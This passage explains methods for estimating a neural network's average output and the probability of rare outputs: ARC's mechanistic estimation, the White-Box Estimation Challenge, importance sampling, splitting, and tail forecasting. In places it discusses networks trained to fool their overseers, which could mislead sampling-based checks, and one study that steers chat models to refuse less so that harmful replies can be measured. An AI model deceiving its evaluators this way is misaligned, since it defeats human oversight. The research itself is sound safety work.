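Some of the researchers' progress is on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the second set of weights. *Competing with sampling* explains that cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. The researchers instead approximate the sum inside the output unit by a polynomial in the network's inputs. The estimator receives the polynomial's coefficients as advice, and the researchers believe a program could learn them alongside the weights. The cumulants of the sum are then infinite series in these coefficients. When the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, an estimator can add up enough terms by brute force. For less extreme widths, the researchers had only a partial solution in 2025.

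The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) uses trained networks small enough to study weight by weight. Several of them are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the goal is to estimate the network's accuracy.

| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Errors about once in 13,000 | Much cheaper than sampling |
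| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

For the smallest network, the method resembles the exact calculation above. The network's linear regions are wedges of the plane. The network should switch its answer along the line where the two numbers are equal, but it actually switches along a line very slightly to one side. The angle between the two lines gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach this precision. The 32-weight network has more regions, so the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

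The 432-weight network is too complex for that. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others store the largest number excluding some other entry. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number, and the researchers used it to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the other units have many strong connections, and small approximation errors add up, so this understanding doesn't yield a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The center has publicly challenged others to produce such an estimate and would consider it a major breakthrough.

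A random network with four hidden layers of width 256 has more than 300,000 weights. Its average output is still easier to estimate than the accuracy of a trained network with 432 weights, because the statistical properties of the random weights are known in advance.

Estimates from the weights can already help improve some very small networks. Gabriel Wu trained small classifiers on an algorithmic task by adjusting their weights to raise an estimate of their accuracy, and this often worked better than training on the standard objective. Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their method has good guarantees only for random weights.

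Real inputs are a further obstacle because they follow no known formula. The center proposes learning about the inputs from examples but deducing what the network does with them. This can help, for example, with a single ReLU unit whose input is Gaussian with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean that is in fact 0. Averaging the unit's outputs on T examples gives a mean squared error of 0.341/T. Using the examples to estimate the input's mean, and then calculating the average output from that estimate, gives an error of 0.25/T. To use this method on chatbot requests, someone would first have to find a family of distributions that fits them well.

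Since May 2026 the Alignment Research Center has announced efficient estimates for other random problems and a contest to improve its algorithms for random MLPs, but no method that beats sampling on trained networks of realistic size. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, describes its agenda in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely right, is that everything a network does has an explanation good enough to predict its behavior. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives the center about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He points out that, for now, the only way to predict how often a model like GPT-5.6 will solve a certain kind of math problem is to run it and count.

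## Deciding how much to run and how much to deduce

Someone who wants a network's average output can use her computing time to run the network or to deduce the average from its weights. Running works on any network, but deduction so far works well only on a few kinds. Where both are possible, she can compare them by asking how many runs on random inputs it would take to match the accuracy of the deduced estimate.

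### The exchange rate

If a network's output has variance V, the average of N independent random runs has a mean squared error of V/N. A deduced estimate with squared error E is therefore about as accurate as the average of V/E runs.

Take the small network from the first section, whose output is y = ReLU(h1 − h2), with inputs from the standard bell curve. The sum goes as follows:

1. The difference d = h1 − h2 is symmetric about zero and has a variance of 0.3224. Since y² equals d² when d is positive and 0 otherwise, it averages half of that, or 0.1612.
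2. The exact average of y is 0.1784, so the variance of y is 0.1612 − 0.1784² = 0.129.
3. The estimate that includes the covariance of h1 and h2 is 0.2265, which is 0.048 too high.
4. Dividing 0.129 by 0.048² gives 56 runs.

Deducing an estimate worth 56 runs makes sense only if it takes less computation than the runs would. Here the deduction takes a few dozen steps of arithmetic, while 56 runs of a six-weight network take 336 multiplications, so deduction is more efficient. In a network of width n, updating the covariances takes two matrix multiplications per layer, or about 2n³ steps, which is as much computation as 2n runs. At width 256 that is 512 runs, so deducing an estimate worth only 56 would waste most of the computation.

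Random runs also let the owner estimate V from their spread, and so estimate her own error. A deduced estimate comes with no error bar, and the figure of 56 is available only because someone worked out the exact average. The owner can also keep improving her answer with more runs, while the deduced figure stays at 0.2265 until someone finds a better argument.

### What a run shows about other inputs

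In the previous section's example, a hundred inputs all gave an output of 1. Sampling gave an estimated average of 1, while the estimate from a mechanistic estimator with no explanation stayed close to its default of 0.

The case for sampling is strong. If fewer than 95 percent of all inputs gave an output of 1, the chance that a hundred random inputs would all give 1 would be less than 0.6 percent. This holds for every network, including a sabotaged one, because the weights can't influence which inputs the owner draws. An owner who has to bet on the average output today should bet close to 1.

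The mechanistic estimate is a poor guide for betting, but the Alignment Research Center doesn't intend it for that. Someone who samples the network can infer that there is some reason for the hundred 1s without learning what it is. The center wants a method that has to find the reason, because the reason might also determine what happens on inputs that nobody can sample. Until it has an explanation, the center's estimator treats every output as a separate coin toss, like the prior in an earlier section.

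The rule also covers the network's parts. If two hidden units rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not assume that they do so in general. The Alignment Research Center rejects sampling as evidence about the network because training has optimized the weights to look good to the people who judge the model, and possibly to fool them. It accepts sampling for facts about the inputs, such as the share of users who want help with homework, because nobody has optimized those. An estimator may still pick at random which cases to examine closely.

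This worry applies less to averages than to other questions. A deceptive network can't bias a random sample of the inputs its owner cares about, but it can still mislead her if the inputs she samples from differ from the ones that will arrive, or if the outputs she fears are too rare to appear in the sample.

### Even and odd numbers of prime factors

The center illustrates the two attitudes with a problem from number theory, which is to estimate what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 10 = 2 × 5 has two and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. If each number is assigned +1 when its count is even and −1 when it is odd, the problem is equivalent to estimating the average of these signs.

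A sampler that factors 10,000 random numbers and averages their signs has a typical error of 0.01. A mechanistic estimator presumes that both signs are equally common and that the signs of different numbers are unrelated, so it starts at 0. Each number it factors then moves the estimate by 1/2^30, so after 10,000 numbers the estimate is still within 0.00001 of 0.

If those assumptions hold, deduction does far better than sampling. The average of 2^30 independent coin tosses is typically about 1/2^15, or 0.00003, from zero. The initial guess of 0, which requires no factoring, is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from a billion random draws. The true sum for the first billion numbers is −25,216, which gives an average of −0.000025, so the guess is about as accurate as the theory predicts.

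If the presumptions were wrong, sampling would be just as clearly the better method. Suppose 51 percent of the numbers had an even count, so that the average sign was 0.02. Forty thousand random draws would be enough to reveal this, because their typical error is a quarter of that average. The mechanistic estimate would still be within 0.00004 of zero, and without a new argument the estimator would have to work through a large share of the billion numbers to get close to 0.02.

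Mathematicians proved long ago that the two signs are equally common in the long run. The center's researchers note that the other presumption, that different signs are unrelated, had no proof but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. A proof found with AI settled that hypothesis in November 2026, so its consequences are worth checking.

The hypothesis is equivalent to a bound on this sum: for any ε above 0, the sum of the first N signs is eventually smaller than N^(1/2 + ε). The average therefore shrinks almost as fast as it would for coin tosses, which is what the guess of 0 relies on. The bound is guaranteed only for large enough N, which may not include 2^30. The center's remark is right about the size of the sum but overstates independence, because signs can satisfy the bound and still be related. For example, the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 has sums of only 0 or 1, yet each sign determines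 the next. Chowla's conjecture, a different statement, includes the claim that the signs of neighboring numbers are unrelated in the long run.

Taken literally, the independence claim is false. Doubling a number adds one prime factor and flips its sign, so the sign of i determines the sign of 2i, and the two cancel in the sum. We can group each odd number with its doublings up to 2^30. The signs in a group alternate, so they add up to 0 if the group has an even number of members and to the odd number's own sign otherwise. This leaves about 358 million unknown signs instead of 1.07 billion, which cuts the expected squared error of the guess by a factor of three.

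A mechanistic estimator may use this link for numbers that nobody has factored, because the link follows from arithmetic rather than from a pattern in the cases tried. The center claims more generally that whenever a presumption of independence fails, some such argument explains why, and an estimator given that argument as advice can correct for the failure.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned this claim into a target that it calls the matching sampling principle. In its first version, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the number of weights. Given the weights, the explanation and any tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

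1. It takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² forward passes.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is the expected squared error of 1/ε² random runs.
3. It is mechanistic.

The explanation is for a program to read, and people may find it as hard to understand as the weights themselves.

This version has a flaw, because the explanation could contain the answer. For the small network, the explanation could be just the number 0.178, which the estimator could copy. The center fixes this by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asking for the average over x for a randomly chosen c. In a chatbot, c might be a user's request and x the random numbers that select each word of the reply. If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 different averages, far too many to list in an explanation the size of the network. The estimator only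 has to be accurate on average over c, because a particular context might encode an intricate program, and no explanation written beforehand could cover every program.

An explanation also has to be findable to be useful. In the version that the center calls "train and explain", every training procedure has a matching explaining procedure, which has access to the same random choices and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If explaining took as long as training, the total computation would double, which the center considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

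The estimator doesn't have to check that its explanation is true. The center gives the example of a training procedure that tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average is, by chance, extremely high. An explaining procedure with access to the training run could report this but couldn't give a short proof of it. The center estimates that requiring explanations the estimator can check would multiply the allowed time by the number of weights. An owner who receives such an estimate would therefore be relying on whoever produced the explanation.

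### The argument for the principle

The center bases its argument on a circuit that takes 100 yes-or-no values and returns 0 or 1. Suppose a default calculation gives an average of 0.5 but the true average is 0.49. With 2^100 inputs, a gap that large can't arise by chance from unrelated cases, so some structure must produce it. A sampler detects the gap after about 10,000 runs. A mechanistic estimator needs information about the structure, and the center considers two forms it could take.

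Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same input. Suppose a circuit returns 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1 and x2 and x3 are both 1. The default estimate is 1/16, but the true figure is 1/8 because x2 appears twice. If the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can correct its figure without running anything.

Alternatively, only the first ten values may affect the output, and the circuit may happen to return 1 in 49 percent of the 1,024 possible cases. Nothing explains that 49 percent, because the share of heads in 1,024 tosses of a fair coin is often that far from half. So the explanation only identifies the ten values that matter, and the estimator runs the circuit on each case.

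When there isn't time for all 1,024, it runs what it can and counts the rest as half 0 and half 1. If the outputs behave like coin tosses, its mean squared error after 512 cases is 1/8192, compared with 1/2048 for 512 random runs, and is at most a quarter of the sampler's however many cases it checks. This example shows why the center promises only to match sampling in general. When part of a network's behavior is effectively random, the only way to learn about it is to run the network, and the gain over sampling is a modest constant factor. The hope is that a method good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

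The principle covers clever sampling methods as well as simple ones. Any program that uses random numbers to estimate an average is itself a computation with random input, so the principle implies that some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate as the program in about the same time.

So far the support consists of solved cases. Besides random MLPs, the center has an algorithm for the share of directions that lie on the positive side of all k random planes. This is the same problem as finding how often every ReLU unit in a layer is off. In the small network, both units are off 35 percent of the time. The algorithm takes the planes one at a time and, after each, replaces the running answer with its best polynomial approximation of limited degree. Similar methods handle random logical formulas and the permanent of matrices filled with random signs. In all of these cases the randomness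 has a known form, and no explanation is needed.

### Objections to the principle

The first two conditions mean little without a formal definition of "mechanistic". A program that ran the network on a fixed, well-spread list of inputs would often satisfy both, but nobody at the center would call it mechanistic. The center's rough test is whether a method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but its researchers concede that the test isn't quite right.

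For about six months in 2026, the researchers tried to replace the word "mechanistic" with a formal criterion. A sampler's expected squared error is V after one run, V/2 after two, V/3 after three and so on, and the sum of these errors grows without limit. The researchers conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator that keeps this sum finite, which requires beating sampling by a factor that grows slowly, like a logarithm. If so, they could have searched for estimators with a finite sum, a property AI systems can check, and expected many of them to be mechanistic.

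Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this doesn't work in general. They had found estimators with the property for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. Then an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. The counterexample applies to a version of the conjecture that counts queries instead of computing time, so Hilton and colleagues call the main conjecture only very likely false. They also point out that quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs evenly, often has the property without being mechanistic. They regard the result as only a small piece of evidence against the matching sampling principle itself, but it leaves the principle without a formal statement that anyone could prove or refute.

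A more technical difficulty is that many of these estimates rely on series, some of which are asymptotic. The early terms of an asymptotic series bring the sum closer to the answer, but later terms move it away again. An estimator built on such a series therefore stops improving at some point, while the principle requires it to match any accuracy that enough random runs could reach.

Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, are also unsolved, even when the weights are random. In an ordinary random network, each layer's weights are drawn independently, so an estimator can treat what one layer does to its input as unrelated to what the next one does. That assumption is no longer justified when the weights are reused. Recurrent networks can also carry out any program, and the center expects interesting structure to arise far more often in random recurrent networks than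 in random MLPs. It thinks that solving the recurrent case might provide most of what is needed for the full principle.

If the principle holds for random computer programs with a step limit, a single estimator with no explanation would have to approach the right average for every program as it was given more time. It would have to discover each program's structure itself. The center describes this consequence as arguably bold.

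### A public test

Since May 2026, anyone has been able to compare deduction with sampling in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which the Alignment Research Center runs with the contest company AIcrowd. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that the center's own methods break down as networks get deeper and that it wanted outsiders to improve them. The center allowed every method, including sampling, but wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to be mechanistic.

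In AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, an entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average output of every unit over standard Gaussian inputs. Only the last layer counts toward the score, and the organizers get the reference answer by running the network on a very large number of random inputs. A counter records the arithmetic, so faster hardware gives no advantage.

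The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget the entry used, and lower is better. In the main rounds, the multiplier couldn't fall below 0.1. Halving the number of random runs doubles the mean squared error and halves the multiplier, so plain sampling gets the same score whether it uses all of the budget or a tenth. Dividing plain sampling's score by an entry's score shows how many times better the entry is for the same computation.

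| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget, in arithmetic operations | 6.8 × 10^10 | 2.72 × 10^11 | 2.2 × 10^12 |
| The same budget in forward passes | 65,000 | 65,000 | 65,500 |
| Prizes | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

*Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (AIcrowd, 2026) gives the budget and depth for Phase 1. The number of forward passes is calculated by counting one multiplication and one addition per weight.

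### Phase 1: deep networks favor running

The best-performing methods in Phase 1 were mostly variations of sampling, according to the organizers in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), lists the published methods and their public leaderboard scores.

| Phase 1 method | Score, in units of 10^−7 | Compared with plain sampling |
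|---|---|---|
| Cumulants, with a compressed fourth order | 16.5 | 2.6 times worse |
| Plain sampling | 6.47 | |
| A fixed set of evenly spread inputs | 1.55 | 4.2 times better |
| Evenly spread inputs with a deduced correction | 0.91 | 7.1 times better |
| Top of the final public leaderboard, method unpublished | 0.18 | 35 times better |

The fixed set of inputs comes from *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026). The small network shows why such sets work. It has no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and the average depends only on how the output varies with direction. Twelve inputs at 30-degree intervals, starting on the x1 axis and each at the average distance of 1.253 from the origin, give an average output of 0.172, though only three of the outputs are positive. The error is 0.006, which is typical of about 3,000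 random runs.

In 256 dimensions, tens of thousands of points still leave wide gaps between directions, so the gain is much smaller. The participant kaileh57 calculated that the largest such design, with 66,048 inputs, has an expected error 33 percent below that of random inputs taken in opposite pairs. A proof summarized by jamesrahenry shows that no fixed set of that size with positive weights could improve on this by more than about 0.02 percent, on average over very wide random networks. Much of the remaining advantage over plain sampling came from using less computation per run, because entrants skipped units that were almost always off and multiplied matrices by faster methods.

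These entries use the structure of the problem but very little of any particular network's structure. They rely on the fact that outputs scale with distance, and assume that untested directions resemble the tested ones. So by the center's standard they are sampling methods, even though they use no random numbers.

Cumulant methods did poorly because their errors build up from layer to layer. In one comparison, jamesrahenry tested a basic estimate from the weights against random sampling with the same amount of computation, enough for a number of runs equal to twice the network's width. The depth at which sampling matched the estimate's accuracy rose with width, from below 24 layers at width 64 to 32 at width 256 and at least 48 at width 1,024. The Phase 1 networks had width 256 and 32 layers, so the two methods were about equally accurate on them.

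Another entrant, trim_qewas, found that correcting one part of a well-tuned estimator could make its estimates less accurate. Replacing the estimator's variances with the true ones raised the error 8.5-fold, because mistakes elsewhere had been canceling the errors in the variances. The same kind of cancellation gave the right answer for the small network in the previous section.

### Phase 2: wide networks favor deduction

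For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep. They said they did this to make cumulant methods more competitive, so the outcome shows how well deduction works on networks chosen to favor it.

A participant who competed alone, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, published a full account in September while in about tenth place. Plain sampling scores about 1.2 × 10^−6 on these networks by 504aldo's figures, which implies an output variance of about 0.079. This puts the successive versions of the entry on the same scale as the 56 runs:

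| Estimate | Worth, in random runs | Cost, in random runs |
|---|---|---|
| Means and covariances only (the organizers' example) | 20,000 | 1,500 |
| With third-order cumulants | 1.8 million | 33,000 |
| With an approximate fourth order | 3.5 million | 32,000 |
| After making the arithmetic cheaper | 3.7 million | 17,000 |

The last version is about 220 times better than plain sampling with the same amount of computation. Leading entries at the time had slightly smaller errors and used 15 or 16 percent of the budget, while 504aldo's used 25 percent. Their methods were unpublished then, and 504aldo could only guess at them, so we can't tell from the leaderboard alone whether the best entries were mechanistic.

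504aldo's estimator isn't entirely deduced either. Its approximate fourth order relies on a rule that one kind of term is proportional to the covariance, with one constant for each of the 16 layers. 504aldo fitted those constants to eight public networks and doesn't know why the rule works. Claude wrote all of the code under 504aldo's direction. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* reserve a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding, and state that the center is less interested in heavy sampling and finely tuned constants. The center awards this prize at its own discretion, which is necessary while "mechanistic" has no definition.

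All these figures come from the public leaderboard. A final run on new networks decides the main prizes, and a participant wrote on the contest forum that the winners will be announced on 15 November 2026. For the broader question, the ranking matters less than the fact that every round uses random weights. A 200-fold advantage on random networks doesn't carry over to trained ones, where the center's researchers have so far failed even with just 432 weights.

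### Using both

The owner can combine both methods. If a deduced estimate is typically as accurate as the average of M random runs, and she also makes N random runs, she should weight the two results in proportion to M and N. The combined estimate is then as accurate as the average of M + N runs. Suppose 100 runs of the small network average 0.16. Combining them with the deduced 0.227, which is as accurate as 56 runs, gives (56 × 0.227 + 100 × 0.16)/156 = 0.184. The deduced estimate gets less weight as she makes more runs, which is right because repeating the deduction never reduces its error.

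She can also deduce the easy part of the average and sample only the rest. The inputs x1 and x2 each average 0, so subtracting 0.218 x1 − 0.141 x2 from every output leaves the average unchanged. Because y tends to rise with x1 and fall with x2, the subtraction also reduces the variance from 0.129 to 0.062, which is the largest reduction a linear formula can give. She then needs about half as many runs for the same precision.

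Both gains shrink when one method is already good. In Phase 1, one entrant found that a correction of this kind gained a factor of 1.42 with random inputs but only 1.04 with evenly spread inputs, which had already removed most of the same variation. A more elaborate version, which deduced the averages partway through the network, reduced the error with evenly spread inputs by about 18 percent. In Phase 2, 504aldo calculated that adding runs to the deduced estimate would be worthwhile only if some technique reduced the runs' variance at least 33-fold, but the best available technique reduced it only 1.5-fold.

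Nobody has produced a deduced estimate for a trained chatbot and shown how many runs it can replace. An owner who wants to estimate the chatbot's average refusal rate should therefore put her whole budget into runs. With 10,000 randomly drawn requests, the typical error is at most half a percentage point.

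## Estimating the chance of outputs too rare to observe

Ten thousand runs are enough to estimate how often a chatbot refuses requests, but they give little information about an output that never appears in them. If the chatbot handles a billion requests a day, that output could still occur thousands of times a day. Estimating its probability from a count of zero requires an additional assumption.

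### What a count of zero supports

If an output has probability p on a random input, the probability that it never appears in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Ten thousand runs without the output therefore rule out probabilities above 0.0003 at 95 percent confidence. At a probability of 0.0003, a billion requests would produce the output about 300,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion runs without the output.

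Below that limit, the count reveals almost nothing about an output's probability. In ten thousand runs, an output of probability 10^−6 fails to appear about 99 percent of the time, and one of probability 10^−20 almost never appears. Seeing no occurrences therefore shifts the odds between these two values by only about 1 percent. Wu and Hilton (2024) start from this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

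If an output's probability p is below 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of runs, the owner would get a smaller average squared error by skipping the runs and answering 0. The squared error of that answer is p², while the average squared error of sampling is p(1 − p)/N. With 10,000 runs and p = 10^−6, sampling also usually returns 0, but about one set of runs in a hundred returns 1/10,000, which is 100 times too high. This makes the root-mean-square error of sampling about 10^−5, ten times that of always answering 0.

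Squared error is a poor measure here, since it rewards an answer that takes no work and contains no information. For an output of probability 10^−6, an estimate of 10^−10 has almost the same squared error as an estimate of 2 × 10^−6, although one is 10,000 times too low and the other only twice too high. Wu and Hilton instead use a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

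p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The measure penalizes underestimating a danger more than overestimating it by the same factor. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of 0 has an infinite loss.

### Multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions

One way past the 3/N limit is to find several less rare conditions that must all hold for the rare output to occur. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a detector that flags a reply as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a flag is 10^−18. Finding a single case by sampling would take around 10^18 runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities.

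Three million runs give only a rough estimate of the product. If each run tests all three conditions, each condition should occur about three times, and there is a 14 percent chance that at least one never occurs. With 300 million runs, the error in the product would be about 10 percent.

The assumption of independence matters far more than these counting errors. Suppose one input in a billion contains a phrase that makes all three conditions true. Each condition's probability rises only from 10^−6 to 1.001 × 10^−6, which three million runs couldn't detect. The correlation between any two conditions is just 0.001, but the probability of all three together is 10^−9, a billion times the original figure of 10^−18.

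The owner therefore has to argue from the weights that no such phrase exists, and allow for the chance that her argument is wrong. If she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that such a phrase exists, her probability of a flag should be about 10^−11, and the 10^−18 is negligible by comparison. If she assumes nothing about how the conditions are related, she can conclude only that the probability is at most 10^−6.

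Wu and colleagues also used cumulant propagation, which tracks some of the links between hidden units, to estimate the probability of rare events in random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. The algorithm used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, or 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, its relative error stayed under 30 percent. Sampling would need about six million runs to match that accuracy.

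The algorithm remained more accurate than every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1/5,695. This is the strongest evidence so far that deduction can estimate probabilities far too small for sampling to estimate with the same compute. But the weights were random, and nobody has repeated the test on a trained network of that size, where strong links like the one in the phrase example are more likely.

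### Searching for the rare output

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is common, and then corrects for the change. Take the small network from the first section, with h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(0.6 x1 + 0.8 x2) and y = ReLU(h1 − h2). Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the owner wants the probability that y is above 4. She can proceed as follows:

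1. Of all the inputs that bring y up to 4, the closest to the origin is (4, −3), where h1 is 4 and h2 is 0. She moves the center of the bell curve there.
2. She draws inputs from the moved curve. About 32 percent of them give a y above 4.
3. She gives each of these a weight equal to its density under the original curve divided by its density under the moved one, which is e^(12.5 − 4x1 + 3x2). For example, the input (4.5, −3) gives y = 4.2, and its weight is e^(−14.5), or 5 × 10^−7.
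4. She adds up the weights and divides by the total number of draws, including those that gave a y of 4 or less.

The true probability is 6.6 × 10^−8, or about one in 15 million. With 1,000 draws, this method's typical error is about 12 percent of that value. Sampling from the original curve would take about a billion draws to be as accurate.

The method assumes that the new distribution covers all the important ways of producing the output. If y could also exceed 4 somewhere far from (4, −3), her draws would almost never land there. Her estimate would usually be too low, and she could not tell this from the draws.

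Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling on language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and fragments of Python code, and drew each token independently. The rare output was one particular token getting the highest score out of 48,262. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs per distribution and chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

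One method estimates how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score, then samples the helpful tokens more often. It treats positions separately, so it can miss tokens that matter only in combination. The other method takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring changes that raise the score. The first method did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

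Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to open-weight chat models. They fixed the request, so the randomness came from sampling the reply's tokens. To make harmful replies common, they added a vector to the model's activations that made it refuse less often. They weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

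The results also show that a single reply can be misleading. Of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent when it always picked the highest-scoring token. When it picked tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, at least one of 10,000 replies was harmful for 74 percent of the requests. The brute-force comparison used 10,000 replies per request, so it can't confirm the estimates that are far below one in 10,000, one of which is 5 × 10^−12.

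*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes another way to search among replies, developed by Dorman and colleagues. Their method cuts a reply at a random point, regenerates the rest, and repeats this with a bias toward replies that score higher on some measure related to the rare output. In that paper's comparison, one complete estimate used 128,000 replies.

### Extrapolating from the network's internal numbers

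Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an example of the output. Wu and Hilton mention a network that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that gives one chosen output is computationally infeasible. But someone who knows what the network computes can immediately get a good estimate of the probability by treating the output as random.

Activation extrapolation is an attempt to estimate the chance of a rare output without finding examples of it. One runs the network on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal values or output scores, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. This relies on the strong assumption that the fitted distribution is accurate far beyond the observed data. In the small network, h1 − h2 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.568. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation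 exceeds 4 with probability 9 × 10^−13, which is about 70,000 times too low.

Wu and Hilton tried a Gaussian fit of this kind and a method based on a presumption of independence. The second method records the network's final internal activations on each of n inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that favors the target token. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial records, and sorting avoids the need to check each one.

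In the researchers' tests, both kinds of importance sampling did best, followed by the method that recombines records. The Gaussian fit was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. However, many of the raw estimates were 0, which makes the loss infinite, so the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An owner with a new question wouldn't have those probabilities.

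*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite for estimates of 0. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned 0. The recombination method never had this problem, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The two parts it recombines are uncorrelated but not independent, so assuming independence biased the estimates upward.

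They also proposed a new method. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates alike, it was more accurate than the older methods on two of the three models and about equal to the best of them on the third. The recombination method did best when the loss heavily penalized underestimates, because it tended to overestimate. An owner who fears a catastrophe more than a false alarm might therefore prefer the recombination method, though its estimates are probably too high.

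### Reaching a rare output in stages

Parulekar and Liu's new method is a form of splitting. It estimates how often each stage occurs among inputs that reached the previous stage, rather than among ordinary inputs, so it can multiply the probabilities without assuming the stages are independent. They apply it to the network's internal numbers and define the stages by how close the target token is to having the highest score. They still have to fit a distribution to those numbers, and their default one treats the coordinates as independent, so part of the independence assumption remains.

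Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting on prompts, which requires no access to the weights. They estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, would produce at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a short prompt:

1. They drew 1,000 prompts at random. The longest tenth of the replies had more than about 878 tokens.
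2. They made random changes to the prompts behind those replies, keeping a change only if the reply stayed above that length, until they again had 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of the replies now exceeded 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated this, and the threshold rose to 8,118 tokens.
4. After one more round, 33.5 percent of the replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000.

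This took 3,700 replies, and ordinary sampling with that many would have found only about one case. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3 percent after 1,900 replies. Ordinary sampling would have found about 25 cases in the same number of replies, so splitting gained little there. Splitting's advantage grows as the output gets rarer, but Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only in the range where they could compare their estimates with direct sampling.

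Eshra and colleagues used 40-token prompts, which a formula chose from random numbers using a small language model's internal representation of words. When they used a different small model, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. They therefore describe their figures as a way to compare models on a common set of prompts, not as estimates of how often users will see such replies.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous requests

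Another approach extrapolates from the most dangerous requests in a test to forecast how dangerous the worst request in a much larger set will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first measure the probability that each test request produces the unwanted reply. This probability might be 1 in 10,000 even if the tester sees only refusals. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

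Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, identifies a few standard shapes that the tail of a distribution usually approaches. Jones and colleagues convert each request's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, which is one of these shapes. The logarithm of the share of requests above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

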